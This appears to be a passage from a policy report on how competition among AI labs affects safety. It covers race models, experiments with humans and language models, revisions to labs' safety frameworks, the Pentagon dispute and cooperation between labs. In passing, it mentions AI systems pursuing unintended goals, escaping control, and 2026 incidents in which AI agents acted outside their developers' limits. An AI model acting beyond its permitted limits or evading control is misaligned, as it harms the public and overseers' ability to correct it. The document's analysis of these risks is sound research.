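The common rule still helps, but it now removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The fitted contest also becomes far weaker. By Gan's formula, a hurdle of 1.7% implies that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the 75% case. The market for AI is the same in both cases, but the more dangerous the race is assumed to be, the stronger the contest has to be to explain why anyone would run it at that speed.

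When the risk assumed in the model is below about 12%, impatience and the shared risk are enough to make labs spend more than half of their computing power on research, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. If lab leaders privately believe something similar, they might go just as fast without caring who wins. That would still be faster than is best for the industry as a whole, because at an assumed risk of 10%, a month's delay removes 0.63% of hazard, well above the 0.25% that a common rule requires.

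Gan's model leaves out harm to outsiders. Its "hazard externality" is the damage that one lab's speed does to the other labs' businesses, and its common rule is the speed at which the three labs would earn the most together. Counting everyone else's lives and property would favor going slower still. Gan also leaves out what customers gain from better AI models, which would favor going faster. The labs in Gan's model gain a great deal from an agreement because a catastrophe would destroy them too, whereas the labs in the invented two-lab example, which counted harm to outsiders separately, gained little. Gan's model is therefore a poor guide to harms that a lab can survive, such as a stranger using its AI to attack a hospital.

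### The accord and open publication

Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which calls for audits but sets no limit on speed, and concludes that the accord will not slow the race. A lab that has signed still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from getting ahead.

The audits could make labs put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. That is a larger improvement than one lab gets by nearly stopping its research, so audits that had this effect would be useful. But the labs would respond to the extra safety by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability of catastrophe would be 4%.

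Much the same happens if audits make safety research more productive. If each month of research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk would drop from 75% to 63% at the labs' old speed, but the labs speed up and it drops only to 66%. In Gan's calculations, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of such gains. However, the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, and Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their job. Writing the accord's four layers of control into law would make them compulsory but wouldn't change the incentive to hurry.

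Open publication does better in theory. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. The shared risk would also stop distorting the labs' choices. Each lab's research would move the whole industry forward, so a lab that slowed down would delay everyone's arrival and reduce everyone's hazard in the same proportion. The industry faces the same trade-off under a common rule, so labs would slow to the same 0.06% without anyone limiting their speed.

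Gan presents this as an ideal and lists three ways in which real publication falls short: labs that publish late keep a head start, labs that keep some research private have a reason to hurry with that part, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. A fourth problem is that criminals can also read them. Gan's catastrophe is an AI system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so the result doesn't cover deliberate misuse of published methods. A lab would also need a reason to publish when its rivals don't, and it's hard to see what that would be without a rule.

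### More labs, or fewer

Gan finds that more labs make the race faster, although some people want several strong labs because they think competition protects the public. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0%, the labs spend 11% of their computing power on research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four labs, the hurdle rises to 10.6%, the labs put all the computing power they don't use for safety into research, and the probability reaches 81%. Each added lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from. It also reduces each lab's share of the total hazard, and a lab counts only the hazard it creates.

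That calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may respond to more competitors by each doing less research. Even then, the total probability of catastrophe rises with each added lab, from one to five, in the cases Gan ran.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

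They also find a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though they should expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The authors think this could explain why some lab leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. The same pressure also gives those leaders an honest reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve it. Critics who see only self-interest in Amodei's proposals may therefore be wrong to reject the rules, even if they are right about the self-interest.

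The effect of a limit on computing power, one of the two methods of pacing Amodei considered, also depends on this cutoff. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. In a crowded market they also make it more dangerous, so a limit would help. But when there are only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety, so a limit could make AGI less safe. The theory alone doesn't show which side of the cutoff a market with three leading labs is on.

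Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can improve welfare in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public project that competes with the private firms. They are also more hopeful than Gan about a single firm's restraint, because they expect competitors to slow down too if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly. Anthropic's recent steps are not a commitment of that kind, because the company calls them experiments.

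Fewer labs would race less, but Zuckerberg's main fear is that a few companies will control superintelligence. Anyone who shares that fear has to weigh it against the gain in safety, so the evidence above doesn't settle how many labs there should be. A shared rule partly avoids this tradeoff because it can slow several labs without merging them.

### When rivals might slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps to it. Real labs can watch each other and react, so they can hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. The safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at top speed. Once the leading firm's AI exceeds that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

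They find three ranges of risk:

1. When the risk is low, the firms race. Neither can be persuaded to stay at the safe level, because racing pays better whatever the other does.
2. When it is intermediate, the firms may race or they may pace. If each expects the other to hold back as long as it does so too, both hold back. If each expects the other to race regardless, both race.
3. When it is high, pacing can last and constant racing can't, since a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

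The boundaries between these ranges depend on three quantities: how fast safety advances compared with a firm's top speed (g), how much a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), and how much its rival's progress lowers it (β). The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's examples, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard in that example is 0.9, which lies between them, so the firms could either keep to the safe level or exceed it. Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries, because a firm that keeps to the safe level then gives up less growth.

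The intermediate range is the most relevant to the events of autumn 2026, because both firms would earn more by pacing but neither can bring it about alone. Public statements like those that followed Amodei's essay might help here by changing what each lab expects of the others. In the low range they would achieve nothing. The boundaries between the ranges depend on the danger to the firms' own profits, so the labs race when a risk is low for them, even if it is high for everyone else. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took the losses to society into account.

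Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. The paper also examines firms that keep new models hidden for some time before release. The longer the delay, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival notices and responds. When the risk is low, pacing fails even with full openness, and when the risk is high enough, pacing survives any delay. In between, pacing can fail if the delay is too long. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, provided that the rival labs learn what the evaluators see.

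A few assumptions make these results more optimistic than they may look. One is that only the leading firm's model creates danger, so a follower that rushes to catch up does no harm on the way. The others are that there are just two firms and that both always know the safe level. Even under the strategy called pacing, a leader keeps racing if its model is already too far above the safe level, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

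Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic result. In that model too, a catastrophe would hurt both players, but fear of it delays neither. The loss appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out when each decides when to act. Tan finds that the worse the possible catastrophe, the more circumstances there are in which players deploy a system that does more harm than good.

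The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. The size of a possible catastrophe gives a firm a strong reason to wait if it believes that its own restraint will make its rival slow down, but no reason if it believes that the rival will cause the same catastrophe anyway. Whether labs wait therefore depends at least as much on their beliefs about each other as on their beliefs about AI.

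Competition can even make firms wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. Releasing first brings a larger market share, because early users supply data and find switching inconvenient. But if the two products use similar technology, a firm can also learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. When the products are probably safe, the firms release too early. As the chance that they are unsafe rises, each firm starts to wait for the other to take the risk. When that chance is higher still, neither releases early, and neither would if they cooperated.

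"Too long" here means longer than the wait that would maximize the two firms' combined profit. Choi and colleagues find that when a failure would greatly harm society, it is usually best if neither firm releases early, so the waiting may benefit outsiders. Similar technology can also make a rush more likely, because if both products are likely to be safe together, each firm has more to gain from releasing first. The leading labs build their models in broadly similar ways.

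This is the one model here that counts harm to society separately from harm to the firms. For a single firm, the right level of liability depends on how much of the benefit the firm keeps. Suppose a product earns the firm 10 and gives its customers another 20. The firm keeps a third of the benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm. Paying for all the harm would make it too cautious. But with two firms, this level of liability can be too low, because it doesn't reduce the advantage of being first. The paper therefore makes a case for regulating releases directly. The model also assumes that a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which fits a faulty chatbot much better than an AI system that has escaped control.

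### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as the models predict. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

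The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that wiped out all the points from the race. The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the greater the risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data didn't support two predictions the researchers had made in advance: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

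The level of risk mattered surprisingly little, even though it greatly changed the payoffs. In a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 7 if it is 90%. This suggests that large penalties might not make labs careful, though these were strangers playing for small sums, and a company with lawyers and a board would probably calculate more carefully. Even the difference between 64% and 56% is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

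After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The estimate depends heavily on the method, though. For a player who had just chosen Safe, a fuller version of the same analysis gives 1.8 times. The preregistered method, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives only 1.3 times, just short of statistical significance. Part of what looks like copying may therefore be a difference between pairs.

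The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is less well supported. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a barely significant effect. Being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, and also in a simpler analysis that didn't let this relationship vary with the previous moves. Fear of falling behind may well matter to labs, but this experiment gives only modest support for it.

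A larger problem with using the experiment as evidence about competition is that no group played alone, so we can't tell how much of the Unsafe play came from rivalry and how much from the 1.4 extra points. The race was also unusually sharp, because a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player could win a nine-round race with a single Unsafe choice, at a setback risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous group. By contrast, in Gan's model, a lab that is a full year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize only 55% of the time.

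The game also puts the risk only on the player who takes it, so nobody outside the race can get hurt. The experiment therefore tests whether people will endanger themselves to win, while the public worries that labs will endanger others. People might take more risks when somebody else bears the loss, or they might take fewer because they feel responsible. A version in which a bystander loses money after a setback would help show which.

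### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human figure of 56%, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. People differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

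The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither shows the steady increase we would expect from Gan's model. This is only weak evidence against Gan's model, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

It is doubtful whether the models understood what they were doing. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changes the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The larger models may do better, but the researchers didn't give them the same test.

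Telling a model to play a company head who liked taking risks, instead of a very cautious one, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own taste for risk, which the first experiment measured with a choice of gambles, had almost no connection with how they played.

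## What labs have done to testing, commitments and cooperation under pressure

The labs' own record is better evidence of what rivalry does to safety work than experiments in which players risk a few pounds. Since 2023, labs have shortened some tests and withdrawn some promises, but they have also begun to publish and share things they used to keep private. It is often hard to tell whether rivals caused a change, but it helps to ask whether the people involved named competitors as the reason, and whether a lab without competitors would have had the same reason to make it.

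### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, but some testers of o3, a new reasoning model, had less than a week. People involved said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* reports that the newspaper's account came from eight people. One tester called the rush "a recipe for disaster" and attributed it to demand for the model.

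The comparison probably exaggerates the cut, because it sets the whole testing period for GPT-4, six months, against the time some of o3's testers got, less than a week. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had three weeks, which is still less than an eighth of six months. It warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further abilities or risks. METR also had to test an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI said such versions were "basically identical" to the final product, but a former member of its technical staff called the practice bad. Small differences can matter, because the last stages of training often affect what a model refuses to do.

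OpenAI's broader answer was to automate tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from April 2025, explained that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on each frontier model and decides beforehand which scores would suggest a dangerous ability. An internal safety group reads the results and can order a "deep dive", such as trials by human experts or work in a biology laboratory. If the scores stay below the chosen levels, the group may let the model go ahead without one.

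That is a sensible way to check a small update. But if the automated tests miss a danger, the lab might not run the slower tests that would have found it. OpenAI accepts that one round of testing gives only a lower limit on what a model can do.

A lab without competitors would also automate its tests and want to start earning money from a finished model. But it would lose little by giving METR another month, because its customers couldn't leave for a rival in the meantime. Together with what the testers said, this makes it likely that competition was part of the reason for o3's short tests, though how large a part is unknown.

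Labs were also careless that spring about system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not cutting-edge. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model. Swan describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as vague and notes that xAI had published none for Grok 3. Rivalry is a weaker explanation here, because it doesn't take long to write up tests that a lab has already run. The cards were voluntary, and a lab that skipped one faced little more than bad press.

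Another problem by 2026 was that the most informative tests took longer than the time between model releases. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its safety framework, it reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the quick tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

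Tests of whether AI can do AI research have become harder to interpret too. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that this was getting harder to rule out, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. An extra two or three weeks before each release would do little about either problem. Releasing new models less often would help more, at least with the long trials, but no single lab can easily do that while its rivals keep up their pace.

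Outside access has improved, at least at Anthropic. METR's embedded evaluators now have continuing access there, which is much better than three weeks with an earlier version of a model. Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. When outsiders review a report, Anthropic withholds only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and lets them criticize the company. These reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning, though, and may not test the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, points out that the policy at first required such a review only in narrow circumstances. Since April, an outside trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request one.

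### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other lab had one. It included a promise to "temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, a line quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. These are the changes that concern stopping and rivals:

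| Date | What Anthropic promised about stopping | What it allowed for rivals' behavior |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if safety measures fell behind | Looser limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Possibly lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
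| February 2026 | To delay if it has a significant lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them | Its strictest measures become recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | The same, with a note that it remains free to pause at any time | The same |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, the company would pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed stronger security, and wait until that security was ready. If it had no other way to protect an existing model, it would withdraw the model from use or even delete it. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI had become overall and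 press the US government to act.

Williams and Freund explain that before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strict requirements that it might relax if rivals were careless. It now starts with milder ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in use. It had expected to need protection against theft by foreign states for more capable models, but now only recommends that protection for the industry.

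In the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three promises depend on competitors:

1. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if it has to.
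3. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means, roughly, that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

None of these promises requires a delay when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation that worries people most. It is also the most likely situation, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic complained that under its old policy, developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" if careful labs paused. But under the new policy, one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from its second promise, so the lab with the weakest protections still has a great deal of influence.

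### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that it made little sense to commit alone if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Labs rarely cite their rivals so openly as a reason for weakening a safety promise.

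Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), however, that its main purpose was to fix flaws in the policy's design. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so no single launch by a rival is likely to have prompted it. One flaw was that the old policy discouraged honest assessment, because Anthropic might have to stop for a long time if staff declared that a model had crossed a threshold, which put pressure on them to conclude that it hadn't. Another was that Anthropic's leaders thought they might well need the next level of security within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to reach it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as drastic.

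A lab without competitors would have faced the same flaws, but it could have waited until its security was good enough. Waiting would have cost money, but no rival could have overtaken it. So even on Karnofsky's account, rivalry seems to be a necessary part of the explanation, because it turned an expensive requirement into one that Anthropic wasn't willing to meet. But Anthropic acted in anticipation. It writes in the policy that the situation it fears, having to pause while careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

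The lack of regulation is a more awkward excuse, because labs help decide what regulation there is. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long warned about unregulated AI, told Axios that the companies had stalled broad regulation for years and that the race is "their fault". He argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Swan notes that Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required many developers to audit their models and publish safety evaluations. Williams and Freund criticized Anthropic more mildly in March 2026, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should push harder for it. Amodei has since partly met this criticism by calling for binding rules in June and November.

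### Whether a promise to stop alone protects anyone

In its defence, Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful lab would deprive the world of that lab's safety research and influence without making anyone safer. Karnofsky adds that a pause might not work as a warning either. He expects a long period in which labs can neither show that their models are safe nor persuade others that the models are dangerous. A lab that stopped during that period would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

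Williams and Freund were fairly negative about the rewrite at first but changed their minds. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the footnote, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

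One lab's restraint can remove part of the danger even while its rivals keep racing, as in Gan's model, so the claim that stopping alone protects nobody is too strong. A promise that a lab might break can still be useful, because breaking it is embarrassing. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. By pausing, the company would also have shown the world that it considered the danger serious. A report that concludes the risk is too high but justifies the release anyway won't have that effect.

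The old policy did get some results. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. It gave many departments with other priorities a shared goal, though he isn't sure that the goal deserved so much of the company's effort. The corresponding security standard shows that a lab can also meet a deadline by adjusting the requirement. In May 2025, the month it put the standard into effect, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the models. Anthropic's reason was that so few people could carry out such a theft that it barely affected the risk. Karnofsky has since written that stopping such thefts would have been unrealistic in the time available.

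The change also damaged trust. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. Another writes that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider labs' safety commitments worthless.

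Later events have reflected better on Anthropic than those critics expected. In November 2026 it postponed training its next models by at least six weeks, though no promise obliged it to. Evidently a lab can still pause after dropping its promise to do so. But a six-week delay at a time of Anthropic's choosing is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended stop in its old policy. Rivals and governments also cannot plan around such a delay, because Anthropic is free to decide differently next time.

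### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's allowances for rivals

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, whereas Anthropic's old footnote applied even when a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also set three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Swan mentions the clause but omits these conditions, which makes the clause sound more reckless than it is.

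The last condition limits how far a race to the bottom can go. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 and a careless lab releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 40. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 41, and so could a third lab with the same clause, but neither could use the other's cut as a reason to go below 40. They could go lower only if that careless lab, or another one, went lower first. The condition therefore gives some protection, but not much if the careless lab's safeguards are very weak.

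Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some protections benefit society only if "all relevant organizations" provide similar ones. When the lab decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers what is already available. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't accompany this reasoning with a promise to announce such a decision or to keep stronger safeguards than the careless lab.

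The reasoning is fairly good for misuse but much worse for an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make such a system safer. Google DeepMind partly respects this difference. It considers rivals' safeguards when judging whether a risk of misuse is acceptable, but doesn't list them among its considerations for deploying models that could greatly speed up AI research. It does consider them when deciding how well to guard any of these models against theft. OpenAI's clause covers every danger that its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself, so much depends on the condition about overall risk.

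Still, labs facing the same competitors have revised their frameworks differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with it through its rules for using its products. Google DeepMind's framework does include harmful manipulation. In April 2026, the lab also added a lower tier of capabilities to watch, so that it can respond before a model reaches the most dangerous level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered this an improvement but found that the framework still relies on the lab's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

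### The Pentagon contract

Around the time Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, it refused to give way to one of the most powerful customers in the world. This makes it hard to explain the dropped promise as simply putting business first.

Anthropic says it asked for assurances about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the government would not accept any restrictions. OpenAI, which took on the work, says it shares many of these concerns, but that does not mean it wrote them into its contract.

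A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel label, issued under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

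Rivalry made Anthropic's refusal less effective, but it didn't make the company lower its standard. Anthropic held to its terms and lost the business. If it had been the only lab able to supply such models, the Pentagon would have had to accept those terms or do without. Because OpenAI was available, the Pentagon could drop Anthropic with little disruption. Axios concludes more generally that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

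Whether that is bad depends on who should decide how the military uses AI. People who think an elected government should decide may be glad that no single company had a veto, while those who think surveillance law is too weak will see the loss of a safeguard within hours. The heaviest penalty came from the government rather than the market. Consumers rewarded Anthropic by downloading its app, but another lab considering whether to refuse a military contract will probably give more weight to the government's label.

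### What the labs share

Safety frameworks have spread widely. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Some companies have also copied the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. This spread is better evidence for a race to the top than Amodei's stories about recruits, because anyone can read the documents and compare their dates.

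Governments deserve part of the credit for these frameworks, though. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that February. The 17 months it took to follow Anthropic may therefore reflect the deadline more than how quickly good practice spreads between rivals.

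In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that almost all the models it tested, including its own, tended to flatter users. Companies don't usually invite a main competitor to look for faults in their products and publish them. But the tests covered models that were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a launch or show the other what it was working on.

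Labs exchange much of what they know about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it planned to give the forum and government AI safety institutes its confidential lists of the weapons-related abilities that worry it most. OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary testing agreements with the US government since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

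Rivals have good commercial reasons to cooperate on such things. If a criminal uses any lab's model to make a weapon, the whole industry will suffer, and a lab gives away little by describing an attack it has seen. Nothing the labs shared before the talks of September 2026 committed any of them to test for longer or to train more slowly. Those are the decisions that could make a lab lose its lead. Karnofsky doesn't regard better coordination between labs as a main goal of safety frameworks.

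Labs have also become more open about their own failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small breaches of its policy, including a round of tests finished three days late. It then extended the interval between full rounds from three months to six, explaining that the old schedule had led to frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. After the much more serious incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted outside their developers' limits, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on what had gone wrong. These reports help other labs avoid the same mistakes, but they also give competitors and plaintiffs something to use against the lab that publishes them. Labs are therefore likely to disclose less than the public would want, unless the law requires all of them to disclose their failures.

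## Which other lawful tactics harm the public, and which harm only rivals

Labs also outbid each other for researchers, buy chips far in advance, sell at a loss and pay for election campaigns. These tactics don't directly change how long a lab tests a model. Four questions help to sort them. Who does the tactic harm? Does the harm reach people who neither make nor buy AI? Does the tactic shorten safety work or weaken safety rules? And which law, if any, applies?

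Most tactics that look ruthless do little harm outside the industry. The two that could most clearly harm the public are setting a launch date to beat a rival, which can leave less time for testing, and funding campaigns against safety laws.

### Hiring researchers

In 2025 Meta tried to recruit Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with a package worth up to $1.5 billion, assuming top bonuses and a strong share price. Tulloch refused, joined a few months later on undisclosed terms, and resigned in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that he had put off leaving until Meta launched Muse.

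The companies describe such offers differently. According to an essay on AI pay that Huxiu published in November 2026, Meta was reportedly offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers to researchers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the sums fairly cheap compared with the value the company creates. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

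The essay argues that a lab bids for a researcher according to what it would lose if a rival hired them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher creates $20 million of new value for the lab that hires them and also lets it take $30 million of business from its competitor. The lab that hires the researcher gains $50 million, and the other loses $30 million. Each will therefore bid up to $80 million for someone who adds only $20 million to the industry. The remaining $60 million is the $30 million of business a lab would take from its rival plus the $30 million it would avoid losing.

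Most of the money goes to the researcher, so it is mainly a transfer from shareholders to staff rather than a waste. Rivals lose people or have to pay more to keep them. Meta doesn't seem to have gained much, at least in numbers. By one count the essay cites, it hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

Researchers also take know-how with them. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the hiring market in China, describes labs as paying for "recipes", such as how to mix the training data and which methods to avoid. When people who know a recipe change employers, the recipe spreads and the whole industry improves, which benefits customers. Researchers can spread good safety methods just as easily, but they can also help a careless lab catch up.

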